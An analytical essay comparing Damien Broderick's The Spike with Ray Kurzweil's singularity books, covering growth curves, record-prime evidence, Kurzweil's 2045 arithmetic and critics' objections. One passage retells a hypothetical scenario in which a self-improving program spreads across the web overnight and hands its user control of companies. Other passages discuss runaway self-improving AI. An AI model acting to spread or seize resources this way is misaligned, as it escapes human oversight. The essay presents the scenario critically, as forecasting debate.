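# Damien Broderick's The Spike and Ray Kurzweil's singularity books: a comparison

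## The idea of a singularity and Broderick's case for it in The Spike

A technological singularity is a point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, changes the world so fast or so deeply that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Mathematicians and science fiction writers had explored the idea for decades before anyone wrote a book about it for the general public. Damien Broderick, an Australian, was among the first to write one, and Ray Kurzweil, an American, soon followed.

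Broderick (1944–2025) came from Melbourne. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*, he held a doctorate in the semiotics of fiction and science, published his first novel in 1970 and won several Ditmar Awards, Australia's science fiction prizes. He wrote about technology as a novelist and critic who read a lot of science. Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, is an inventor whose companies built a reading machine for the blind in the 1970s and a music synthesizer in the 1980s.

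Reed Australia published Broderick's *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future* in 1997. "The Spike" is his name for the singularity, after a curve that runs flat for millennia and then shoots upward. In 1998 an admirer on an internet mailing list told newcomers to order the book by mail from Australia, and Broderick's reply, *Spike or Swell*, gave a bookshop's address. Kurzweil's first singularity book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, followed in 1999. Tor in New York published a revised *Spike* in 2001, with the new subtitle *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*. Broderick could therefore respond to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the revised edition, but both editions came out before Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

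### Vinge's argument

Both men followed Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

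Vinge's reasoning starts from the speed at which problems are solved. Natural selection has to try out each solution in the world, while people can test solutions in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind better than ours would be faster again, and it could work on building a still better mind in still less time. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described this loop in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge concluded that our forecasts would then lose their basis, because they assume that people, or something no cleverer than people, will be doing the inventing.

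Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might develop it, or large computer networks and their users might develop it together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous few decades.

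The term "singularity" predates Broderick, who quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant that ordinary progress was accelerating. Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman minds, without which he expected only a glut of technical riches. Broderick used the word for both the rate of change and the event.

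### Three curves

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where something becomes infinite. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes the relevant kind, in which a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity. Whether technology could grow like that depends on which curve it follows.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. If it starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $T$ years, then after $t$ years it is

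$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

The curve has a finite value at every date, so it has no vertical asymptote (an upright line that a curve approaches but never crosses).

Hyperbolic growth does have one:

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{t_s - t}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $t_s$ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The quantity doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With a century to go, the next doubling takes fifty years, the one after it twenty-five, then twelve and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit in before $t_s$. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to human population in 1960 and found that it reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 was a little over eight billion. Yakovenko's own fit, with data up to 2023, has population entering the hyperbolic regime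 around 1700 and reaching infinity in 2030. Since no physical quantity can become infinite, a hyperbola fitted to one must fail before $t_s$, even if it has matched the data for three centuries.

The S-curve describes a single technology that starts slowly, rises fast and levels off:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}.$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate and $t_m$ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so you cannot tell from early data whether growth is following this curve or a true exponential.

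Any exponential drawn on ordinary graph paper looks like a spike if the time scale is long enough. Everything before the last seven doublings lies in the bottom 1 per cent of the height, because $2^{-7}$ is about 0.008. The curve is therefore visibly above the floor for most of the width of a chart that spans ten doublings, but if the chart spans a thousand, the curve stays close to the floor for more than 99 per cent of the width and then shoots up. If the chart is extended by a few more doublings, the old spike flattens and a new one appears at the new right-hand edge. The writer Kevin Kelly argues from this in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would also have found the singularity arriving just then, so the vertical part is a phantom. He is right about exponentials. But his objection doesn't apply to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity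 at the same date wherever the chart ends, or to Vinge's event, which would happen on some particular day whatever the curve looked like.

Broderick's position is harder to classify. He wrote that he expected an asymptote in the rate of change, which taken literally implies something like a hyperbola. In February 2001 Max More, a philosopher in the same circle of enthusiasts, said that he expected a powerful swell and no sudden spike. Broderick (2001) replied in *That swell spike* that the difference was a matter of perspective. The image of a spike had come to him when he sketched several technological curves that stay fairly flat for thousands of years and rise sharply in the last few hundred, or the last few decades. He thought a swell would probably look like a spike on any diagram covering more than a century. He was agnostic about whether change would eventually run away within days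 or hours, because he did not know what delays the physical world would impose on each upgrade. In his 1998 message he had likewise doubted that the rupture would come overnight, or even within a year, and remarked that the Spike, like all horizons, "will recede as we approach it".

That accurately describes an exponential, and it concedes the point Kelly would make eight years later. It also gives up the asymptote, since a receding horizon, unlike an asymptote, has no date. The most charitable reading is that Broderick used "asymptote" loosely to mean a very steep climb. But if the Spike is a shape that appears from far enough away, people in 1900 were on one too, and they managed to make some forecasts. Steepness alone therefore cannot make the future impossible to predict, and Broderick needs Vinge's event to support that claim.

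### The case for the Spike

Broderick's argument that the singularity is coming does not depend on an asymptote. It has to explain how growth can continue when exponential growth in any one process runs into limits. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, takes his answer from a talk Vinge gave in San Diego in 1995. Vinge said that what looks like one exponential is usually a series of S-curves, with another technology taking over as one levels off. The trend continues as long as a successor arrives in time. Broderick expects successors because chip makers in a fiercely competitive market pay for research into many possible breakthroughs at once, so one of them is likely to take the next step. He adds that this assumes there is a next step and that they can find it.

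If computing power keeps doubling every eighteen months and somebody works out the software, even a large error about the brain's processing power changes the predicted date of a machine that can mimic a human mind by only a few decades. Optimists in the mid-1990s thought this would take hardware a hundred or a thousand times better than what they had. Others, who placed the brain's real processing at the level of the cell, thought it would take a millionfold improvement. A factor of a thousand takes fifteen years of doubling, and a factor of a million takes thirty. Vinge's paper mentions a minority who thought that the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short, a gap that would take about fifty years to close.

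The physicist Roger Penrose denied that more computing would ever be enough, because he held that consciousness depends on physics as yet unknown. Vinge replies, and Broderick agrees, that if this physics is real and not mystical, engineers can learn to use it, perhaps some decades later. He then asks what they will build five months after that. Once a machine of human ability takes charge of its own design, with its speed and memory doubling every eighteen months or faster, Broderick expects a superhuman machine to follow very quickly by historical standards.

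Artificial intelligence is only one of the routes to a singularity that Broderick considers. People might augment their own brains or upload themselves, copying their minds into computers and running them there. A new intelligence might arise on the internet. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of using tiny machines to build objects molecule by molecule, might transform the material world first; Broderick calls it "minting". Biotechnology might lead to a singularity through work on genes. A group of people might also set out to build an AI that improves itself. Some of these routes would help others, since creating machine intelligence might require nanotechnology or a mastery of biology from DNA upward.

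A list like that is persuasive because only one route has to succeed. If seven routes each had a 30 per cent chance and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 92 per cent. But they are not independent, because AI, uploading and the internet route all need the growth in computing to continue. If it stops, all three become less likely to succeed, so the chance that at least one route works is lower than the length of the list suggests.

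For the internet route, Broderick retells a scenario by Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert, in which a student working at two in the morning connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and uses the combined system to improve itself. By six o'clock it has spread across the whole web, and by the close of trading the student controls a collection of companies. Clemmensen expected something like this before May 2006. Broderick observes that this sounds more like an ordinary person with a powerful tool than a superintelligence. He also reports the economist Robin Hanson's objection that computers had been joining the network for years with no sign of a takeoff. Broderick calls the date preposterous but doesn't rule out the route, since the right mix of people, programs and connections might still come together one day.

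Broderick also described futures without a Spike, which he judged possible but unlikely. War or disaster could end the growth, or the trend could simply stop. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge uses a plague war to delay the event by two centuries because he needed time for a plot. He also described how the trend might stop. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex chips, leaving very powerful machines that never became self-aware. Respectable forecasters of the day assumed there would be no Spike. Broderick cites a 3,300-page US Air Force study from 1996 that described six possible versions of the world in 2025. None included a real break, even the one its planners meant as the extreme high-technology case.

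### How far Broderick trusts the curve

In the same excerpt, Broderick then questions his own case. He says that trends become less reliable the further one projects them, and that extending a curve into the future is ultimately "nothing but guesswork and faith", because scientific discovery comes in shocks and nobody can say what a physicist will come up with in ten years, let alone forty. He also asks why the points on a chart of computing power per dollar should fall on a smooth line when they represent quite different machines. His "somewhat squelching" answer is that an exponential is the next simplest thing to try after a straight line, so people who look for one will tend to find it.

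Broderick invents a "bogosity" scale, an intuitive measure of how much wishful thinking and spin has gone into a claim. He gives evolution, quantum theory and relativity a zero, at least for this year. He gives Flat Earth theory and creation science a 10, and cold fusion about a 9. Many scientists, he says, would put parapsychology in the high 8s and 9s and near-term nanotechnology only a little lower, but he says he is agnostic and gives both a 5. He also gives a 5, "for the moment", to the idea that science is on a rising curve toward human-level AI and superhuman minds.

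The scale is partly a joke, but Broderick gives the central thesis of his book, and one of the main routes to a Spike, the same rating as telepathy. A 5 from an agnostic probably means "I can't tell", which is an honest answer but hard to reconcile with his judgement that futures without a Spike are unlikely.

Broderick also accepts Clemmensen's argument that nobody can sensibly date the singularity ten years ahead, because most of the change needed for it will come in the final year. That is true only if the doubling time is a year or less. With a doubling every eighteen months, the last year supplies about 37 per cent of the total rise. Even when most growth comes late, its timing can be predictable. A bank can calculate to the day when compound interest will turn a thousand dollars into a million. The singularity is hard to date because nobody knows how much computing it needs or whether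 the growth rate will hold.

### The prime numbers

For evidence that it was holding, Broderick looked to the largest known prime number. A prime has no divisors except itself and 1, and finding a very large one takes a lot of computing, so he treated the record as an indicator of computing power. In January 1998 the record was 909,525 digits by his count (the correct figure is 909,526). By 1 June 1999 it had passed two million. Broderick insists that calling this a mere doubling misses how shocking it is, since it amounts to doubling the number itself every eleven seconds for sixteen months. He credits the analysis to Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer nicknamed "Spike".

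The calculation is correct. Both records are Mersenne primes, which have the form $2^p - 1$, and MathWorld's *Mersenne Prime* lists their exponents and discovery dates. The exponent rose from 3,021,377 on 27 January 1998 to 6,972,593 on 1 June 1999. That is 3,951,216 doublings in 490 days, or one every 10.7 seconds.

But written in binary, a Mersenne prime is a row of $p$ ones, and doubling a number adds one binary digit, so the four million doublings turned a row of three million ones into a row of seven million. Anyone can beat that pace with a pencil, because writing a 1 in decimal and adding a zero every second doubles the number about every 0.3 seconds. The meaningful measure is the length of the row, which grew 2.3 times in sixteen months. That is still an achievement, because longer candidates take more work to test and the primes among them get rarer.

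Broderick took the jump in record primes as evidence for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and wrote that the law seemed to be holding up "impressively well". Yet the way people searched had changed just before the jump. Caldwell records in *The Largest Known prime by Year* that a Cray supercomputer found the record prime of September 1996, and that from that November every new record came from the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), whose volunteers run the tests on their own machines. Much of the speed-up came from recruiting more computers, which is weak evidence that the chips inside them had improved.

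Broderick again used Jones's method to forecast a nearly 80 per cent chance of a three-million-digit prime by November 2001. The forecast only just came true. GIMPS (2001) announced that Michael Cameron, a 20-year-old volunteer, had discovered a prime of 4,053,946 digits on 14 November, using software on a grid of more than 205,000 computers. That same night Jones (2001), in *Re: new mersenne?*, quoted the forecast from page 87 of the book and joked that all that remained was to argue over the meaning of "by". One success for a forecast given at 80 per cent is weak evidence for the method.

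The years since then test it better. The doubling times below follow from the dates and digit counts that Caldwell and MathWorld give.

| Record prime | Decimal digits | Average time for the length to double since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 79 | – |
| September 1996 | 378,632 | 3.7 years |
| November 2001 | 4,053,946 | 1.5 years |
| August 2008 | 12,978,189 | 4.0 years |
| October 2024 | 41,024,320 | 9.7 years |

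Broderick wrote when record primes were growing faster than at any other time in the series, and he took this as a sign that the trend was speeding up. It slowed soon afterwards. Caldwell used to publish his own predictions but stopped after the last one proved far off. GIMPS set the record of October 2024 using graphics chips instead of ordinary processors, and it still stood in the autumn of 2026. If the pace of 1996 to 2001 had continued, the 2024 record would have had well over a hundred billion digits. Computing power kept growing enormously in those years, so the slowdown isn't evidence against Moore's law either. The length of the record prime depended too much on who was searching, and with how many machines, to be a good measure of that growth in 1999 or later.

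## Kurzweil's case, and what the two authors share

Broderick half trusted the trend, while Kurzweil thought he knew its cause, which he called the law of accelerating returns. The law holds that evolutionary processes speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. Kurzweil counts technology as an evolutionary process that took over from biology. His *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives a short version: evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create more of it.

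### The law of accelerating returns

Computers are the clearest case. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand. Kurzweil (2005) points out in *The Singularity Is Near* that engineers now design computers on workstations that work out many of the details, and automated factories build them. Better computers therefore speed up the development of the next ones. He finds the same feedback in biological evolution, where DNA provided a way to record what had worked.

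Any single technology still reaches a limit. Kurzweil describes each one as an S-curve and argues that money goes into a replacement as the old technology levels off. He counts five computing technologies since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by 1960 transistors had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. Broderick took the same argument from Vinge's 1995 talk, but Kurzweil supports it with examples from a century of computing hardware.

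Kurzweil also claims that the growth rate itself rises. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he put the doubling time of computer speed per dollar at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year at the time of writing. The speed of a $1,000 computer was then rising by a million instructions per second every day. By 2005, he put the same gain at every five hours. He explains the acceleration by saying that people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more useful.

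An appendix to the 2005 book puts this into equations. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that computing power is proportional to $W$, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Then $W$ grows exponentially. Now suppose that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, at a rate $g$. With $k$ as a constant, this gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k\,e^{gt}\,W, \qquad W(t) = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{k}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right].$$

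This is a double exponential, which eventually outruns any ordinary exponential but still has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil also considered $dW/dt = W^2$, which produces a hyperbola and reaches infinity on a definite date. Broderick had blurred the two curves, but Kurzweil rejected the hyperbola because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the double exponential fits the data. His Singularity therefore has no asymptote. He defines it as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he says it will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

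### What the 2005 book adds

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) already contained the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil says he wrote the book to describe human life after the line between human and machine thought had blurred. In 2005 he traced the word "Singularity" to von Neumann and Vinge, and summed up the 1999 book as an account of the growing intimacy between biological and artificial intelligence. By January 2001 he was using the word as his own name for the outcome. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), machines overtake human intelligence within a few decades, and the Singularity follows. According to *Kurzweil's law* (2001), an article from that November, *The Singularity Is Near* was expected the following year, but it came out in 2005.

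*The Singularity Is Near* dates the Singularity to 2045. Kurzweil proposes to create the software for machine intelligence by scanning the brain, working out how its several hundred regions process information, and running equivalents on faster hardware. He predicts that people will then merge with the machines, and that their combined intelligence will spread outward until it has turned the matter of the universe into computing material.

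### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most startling number is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, then $t$ years later it is $2^{t/10}$, and the century's total is

$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{10}-1\right) \approx 14{,}800 \text{ years}.$$

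The same calculation for the twentieth century gives 14.4 years, so the ratio between the two centuries is 1,024, close to Kurzweil's factor of a thousand. His separate totals, 20 years and 20,000, are higher. They can be reproduced by treating each decade as if it ran throughout at the speed it reaches only at its end, since $10 \times (2 + 4 + \dots + 1{,}024)$ is 20,460. The same shortcut yields his claim that a hundred years of progress would fit into the next 25, whereas the integral gives 30. These differences don't weaken his case for a reader who accepts the ten-year doubling.

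The doubling time matters far more, and its source is in the endnotes. Kurzweil looked at how long new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Between the mobile phone and the Web, adoption times fell by 7.4 per cent a year, which would halve them about every nine years. But that is the steepest fall in the series. The average from radio to the Web was 1.6 per cent a year, which halves adoption times about every 44 years. With a doubling time of 44 years instead of 10, the formula gives roughly 240 years of progress for the twenty-first century.

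Kurzweil could answer that the fall is speeding up, as it is in his figures. But the difference between 240 and 20,000 years then depends mostly on one pair of inventions, and the Web spread quickly partly because people already had telephone lines and computers.

The calculation assumes that "progress" is a single measurable quantity that can be added up in years. Adoption times measure how fast people take up a device, not how much it changes their lives. By Kurzweil's formula, the years from 2000 to 2026 contained 73 years of progress, about five times as much as the twentieth century. Nobody can check that, because there is no agreed way to measure the progress smartphones represent against that of penicillin.

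### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's date comes from a separate calculation, and he shows the steps, starting with an estimate of the brain's computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that part of the retina detects edges and movement ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to reproduce each detection, for a total of a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons involved, so reproducing all of it should take around $10^{14}$ instructions per second. A simulation of how people locate sounds gives a similar figure, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gives $10^{15}$. Kurzweil rounds up to $10^{16}$ calculations per second to be safe. At that rate, ten billion human brains could together perform $10^{26}$ calculations per second.

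Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy $10^{17}$ calculations per second, and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so a single year's new machines will supply $10^9 \times 10^{17} = 10^{26}$ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. He does not call this the Singularity, because he reserves that term for a "profound expansion" of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he projects that $1,000 will buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second. A year's spending will then buy $10^{35}$, a billion times the human total, and he sets the date of the Singularity at 2045.

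| Ingredient | Kurzweil's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per $1,000 in 2005 | over $10^9$ per second | Measured |
| Computing per $1,000 in the early 2030s | $10^{17}$ per second | Extrapolated |
| Computing per $1,000 in the mid-2040s | $10^{26}$ per second | Extrapolated, with doubling times still shrinking |
| Yearly spending on computing | over $100 billion in 2005, $1 trillion by 2030 | Estimated, then assumed |
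| One human brain | $10^{16}$ per second | Estimated from brain regions, then rounded up |
| Human population | 10 billion | Rounded up from about 6.5 billion |
| Threshold for the Singularity | a billion times all human brains | Chosen |

The data give no reason to set the threshold at a billion times the intelligence of the human race. If Kurzweil had chosen equality instead, the same arithmetic would have put the Singularity in the early 2030s.

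Kurzweil's price projections are questionable. If computing per dollar kept doubling every year from its 2005 level, $1,000 would buy $10^{26}$ around 2061, so his date of 2045 requires the doubling time to keep falling. His two future prices are also hard to fit on one curve. They imply a billionfold improvement in about thirteen years, but elsewhere in the chapter he says that a brain estimate too low by a factor of a billion would delay the Singularity by about 21 years. In his appendix, $1,000 buys $10^{26}$ only around 2049.

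Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is easier to defend. If it is a thousand times too low, his forecast slips by only about eight years, for the same reason that Broderick could dismiss large errors. Some of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were also accurate. He expected a supercomputer to reach $10^{16}$ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But this speed is of little use without software that thinks, as Kurzweil acknowledges. He allowed about ten more years for the software, and so predicted that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029.

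### Objections to the evidence

Kurzweil argues that acceleration is much older than computers. He plots major events from the origin of life to the present, with the time since each event on one axis and the gap before the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line. He answers the obvious objection that he chose the events himself by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and he gets the same line.

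Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, had grouped the events on such lists into 28 milestones. Kurzweil's endnotes report Modis's own warnings that some precise dates are unknown, that he arbitrarily assigned an average error to events with only one source, and that the analysis may be wrong to treat every event as equally important. Kurzweil adds that Modis's date for the extinction of the dinosaurs, 54.6 million years ago, is too recent. It is off by about 11 million years, which barely shows on a scale of billions of years. The equal weighting of events is a more serious problem, and Kurzweil's only defence is that the lists agree.

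Agreement between lists rules out one man's bias, but not a bias that every compiler shares. People remember recent events in finer detail, so their lists get denser toward the present. If the gaps between events also shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, as the line implies, events pile up without limit at the present. That is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the year somebody draws the chart, so it doesn't support Kurzweil's date of 2045. Kelly's imaginary chart-maker of 1800 would have drawn much the same line.

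The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, also criticized the book. He argued that people who live by computers feel that everything is accelerating, but that change outside computing and communications had become very slow. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and biotechnology had produced nothing in decades to compare with penicillin or the Pill. He thought only the appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously.

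Quiggin then asked what cheaper computing does to an economy. If the price of computing halves and people respond by buying more than twice as much, they spend more on it in total, and its share of the economy grows. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and it ends up as a nearly free good in an economy that otherwise carries on as before. Communications followed the first path. Its productivity had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, but around 1990 technical progress in the parts that could go digital jumped to about 70 per cent a year. In 2005 Quiggin judged that demand for computing as a whole was only just responsive enough to price for computing's share of the economy to grow. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he would not rule out unprecedented growth.

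Quiggin's question matters for Kurzweil's equation, where the growth rate rises only because resources for computing keep growing exponentially. If demand is too weak, spending falls as computing gets cheaper, and the second exponential disappears. Kurzweil gives a partial answer in the book, where he expects information technology to eventually include the full range of economic activity. That would sustain spending, but it is also what Quiggin wanted him to show.

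Tyler Emerson, defending the book in the comments under the review, answered the common objection that no exponential lasts forever. He pointed to a hundred years of growth through five kinds of hardware, and to the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about $10^{50}$ operations per second. The laws of physics therefore leave plenty of room for growth, but that doesn't guarantee that a new technology will be ready when the old one stalls.

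Other readers objected mainly to how sure Kurzweil was. Peter (2005), in a Bayesian Investor Blog review titled *The Singularity Is Near*, agreed that extending trends like Moore's law works better than most ways of forecasting, but faulted Kurzweil for supporting the method with particular research results. Nanotubes illustrate Peter's criticism, since in 2026 the industry still made its processors from silicon, and computing had become far cheaper anyway. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, accepted that uploads and superintelligent machines might exist in a century, but thought them less likely than enthusiasts supposed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) singled out the step from an exponential trend to a Singularity that is "not just likely but inevitable". Kurzweil does take that step when he calls the Singularity the "inexorable result" of his law. But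 the law is a generalisation from past cases, and it holds only while the feedback continues.

### The common stock

Nearly all the ideas that Broderick and Kurzweil share were in print before either wrote about the singularity. Besides Vinge, they drew on Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) predicted machines that would surpass people and described moving a human mind into one. They also drew on Eric Drexler, an American engineer who argued for molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and suggested using it to repair ageing cells. Broderick also wrote a book about life extension, *The Last Mortal Generation* (1999).

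| Shared argument | In Broderick | In Kurzweil | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive S-curves | Growth continues if there is a next step and chip makers find it | Five computing technologies so far, with a sixth on the way | Vinge's 1995 talk |
| Moore's law | Brings the hardware for a human-level machine within decades | One stage in a trend that began around 1900 | Gordon Moore, then Moravec |
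| Molecular nanotechnology | "Minting", one route to the Spike | Makes goods, repairs bodies and links brains to computers | Drexler |
| Uploading | Another route | Possible, but may need $10^{19}$ calculations per second | Moravec |
| Life extension | Many people now alive may escape ageing | Biotechnology first, then tiny robots in the blood | Drexler |
| Self-improving AI | Superhuman machines soon follow human-level ones | Keeps the trend going when people can no longer keep up | Good, then Vinge |

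Kurzweil knew Broderick's book. His history of the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* mentions both editions of *The Spike*, and he thanks Broderick as an expert reader on "technology acceleration, the Singularity". Moravec and Max More, who had told Broderick to expect a swell, also read Kurzweil's manuscript. Ideas can spread through a circle that small without leaving a written record.

Still, Kurzweil could have made every argument in the table without Broderick. He quotes Good and Vinge directly, uses Moravec's work on the retina and credits Drexler with the foundations of nanotechnology. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), seven years before *The Spike*, he had also predicted that machines would become indistinguishable from people in the first half of the twenty-first century. If he borrowed anything from Broderick, it was most likely the description of the Singularity as the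 "nearly vertical phase" of growth, which sounds like a spike, but any exponential has that shape on a long enough chart. He did not borrow the name, the wide survey of other people's scenarios or the running doubt about all of them, which are Broderick's alone.

They also had different ideas of what counts as evidence. Kurzweil measures things and commits himself to dates, so a reader can change one assumption and see the predicted date move from 2045 to 2061. A reader can't rework a score of 5 on Broderick's bogosity scale in this way. Broderick did try measurement himself, with the record primes, but it misled him.

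Broderick was better than Kurzweil at asking whether a measurement meant anything. Kurzweil based his date on the kind of smooth chart that Broderick distrusted, and he took the smoothness as evidence of a law. He was just as confident about the milestones. He calls their trend "very clear" in the main text and mentions Modis's warnings only in the endnotes.

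## What Broderick said about Kurzweil, and where they disagreed

Broderick's most specific complaint about Kurzweil was that his timetable was too slow. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as Broderick summarized it in his 2000 paper *Tearing Toward the Spike*, computers match the brain's processing power around 2019, people accept machines as conscious by 2029, and humans and machines fuse by 2099. Broderick found it "not clear why this takes an extra 70 years". He doubted there would be a pause of decades once machines could think, though he allowed that AI might prove harder than Kurzweil and Moravec claimed.

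He had a point. Kurzweil later assumed that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. On that assumption, the seventy years from 2029 to 2099 would contain about 13,700 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and it seems unlikely that people and machines would stay separate through that much change.

In 2005 Kurzweil kept 2029 for human-level AI and put the Singularity in 2045. This billionfold expansion of intelligence isn't the same event as a complete fusion, but the wait after human-level AI had shrunk to sixteen years. The writer Calum Chace, in an interview excerpted by Afflictor, said he had never been entirely clear what Kurzweil thinks will happen between the two dates.

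Broderick had a chance to press the matter in the spring of 2006, when The Futurist printed an essay by Kurzweil with replies from Broderick and others, introduced by Tucker in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. Broderick's reply, *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and "Feelies"* (2006), does not mention Kurzweil by name or address the gap in his timetable. Broderick writes that affordable computers might improve a billionfold in thirty years, and that some machines might rival the human mind by then. Most of the rest of the reply is about cheap weapons and idle young men.

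Broderick grew more cautious with time. In his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), a collection of essays on machine minds, he expected machines to reach the highest human level and pass it in the next 25 to 100 years.

| Written | Author | Human-level AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kurzweil | By 2029 | Humans and machines fuse by 2099 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 2029 | Singularity in 2045 |
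| 2006 | Broderick | Perhaps around 2036 | Unforeseeable changes, no date |
| 2014 | Broderick | Between about 2039 and 2114 | Machines may improve themselves "by great leaps", no date |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | 2029 | Minds expand millions of times over by 2045 |

The last row comes from Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* describes him as more confident than ever and quotes his forecast that we will extend our minds "many millions-fold by 2045". His 2005 figure was a billion, so if he meant the new number literally, he was predicting a much smaller Singularity for the same year.

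Broderick based part of his 2014 estimate on an experiment in which Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate what he describes as 1 per cent of one second of human brain activity. Simulating a whole brain in real time would require a machine about 240,000 times faster. That is about eighteen doublings, or 27 years at eighteen months each, and Broderick said perhaps 30. K ran at $10^{16}$ calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's figure for an entire brain, so on Broderick's numbers Kurzweil's estimate was too low by the same factor of 240,000.

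Kurzweil would reply that $10^{16}$ calculations per second is enough to do what the brain does, and that copying every neuron is wasteful. The AI of the 2020s supports this view. Language models acquired their abilities by training, largely on human writing, without anyone first having to simulate a brain.

Kurzweil expected human-level AI early and a long wait between it and the singularity, while Broderick came to expect it later, with little or no wait. If human-level AI arrived in the early 2040s and the Spike followed at once, they would agree on 2045 as the date of the singularity.

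### Would a thinking machine wait?

Broderick's case against a pause follows Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Staring into the Singularity*, supposed that the speed of computers doubles with every two years of work by their designers. Then he let AIs running on those computers take over the designing. The first doubling still takes two years. But the AIs now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one year, and the following two in six months:

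$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

This growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity four years after human-level AI. A machine that can rewrite its own code may shorten the wait further, because it doesn't need a new chip for every improvement. Broderick was still making this argument in 2014, when he wrote that an AI, unlike us, might be able to understand and improve its own source code.

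In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls the logic of runaway AI valid and disputes only the timing. He points out that billions of human-level intelligences already exist. He argues that a hundred people from a shopping mall wouldn't get very far if asked to improve human intelligence, even if they were given the plans for it, and would probably struggle to build a simple computer. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a machine equal to a thousand or a million of them, all thinking at high speed, would set off a rapid acceleration. But a machine that has only just passed the Turing test would be closer in ability to the shoppers. Kurzweil therefore expects a period of consolidation from 2029 to the mid-2040s, in which machines acquire the skills and knowledge they lack.

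The example of the shoppers is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "human-level" means "able to design minds", but it doesn't explain why the consolidation should last about sixteen years. Kurzweil bases his 2045 date on projected computer prices, not on how long a machine needs to learn engineering. In his Futurist essay, he stresses that machines can share what they know far more efficiently than people can. A hundred shoppers would each need years of training to become engineers, whereas only one machine would have to learn engineering for the others to copy what it knows.

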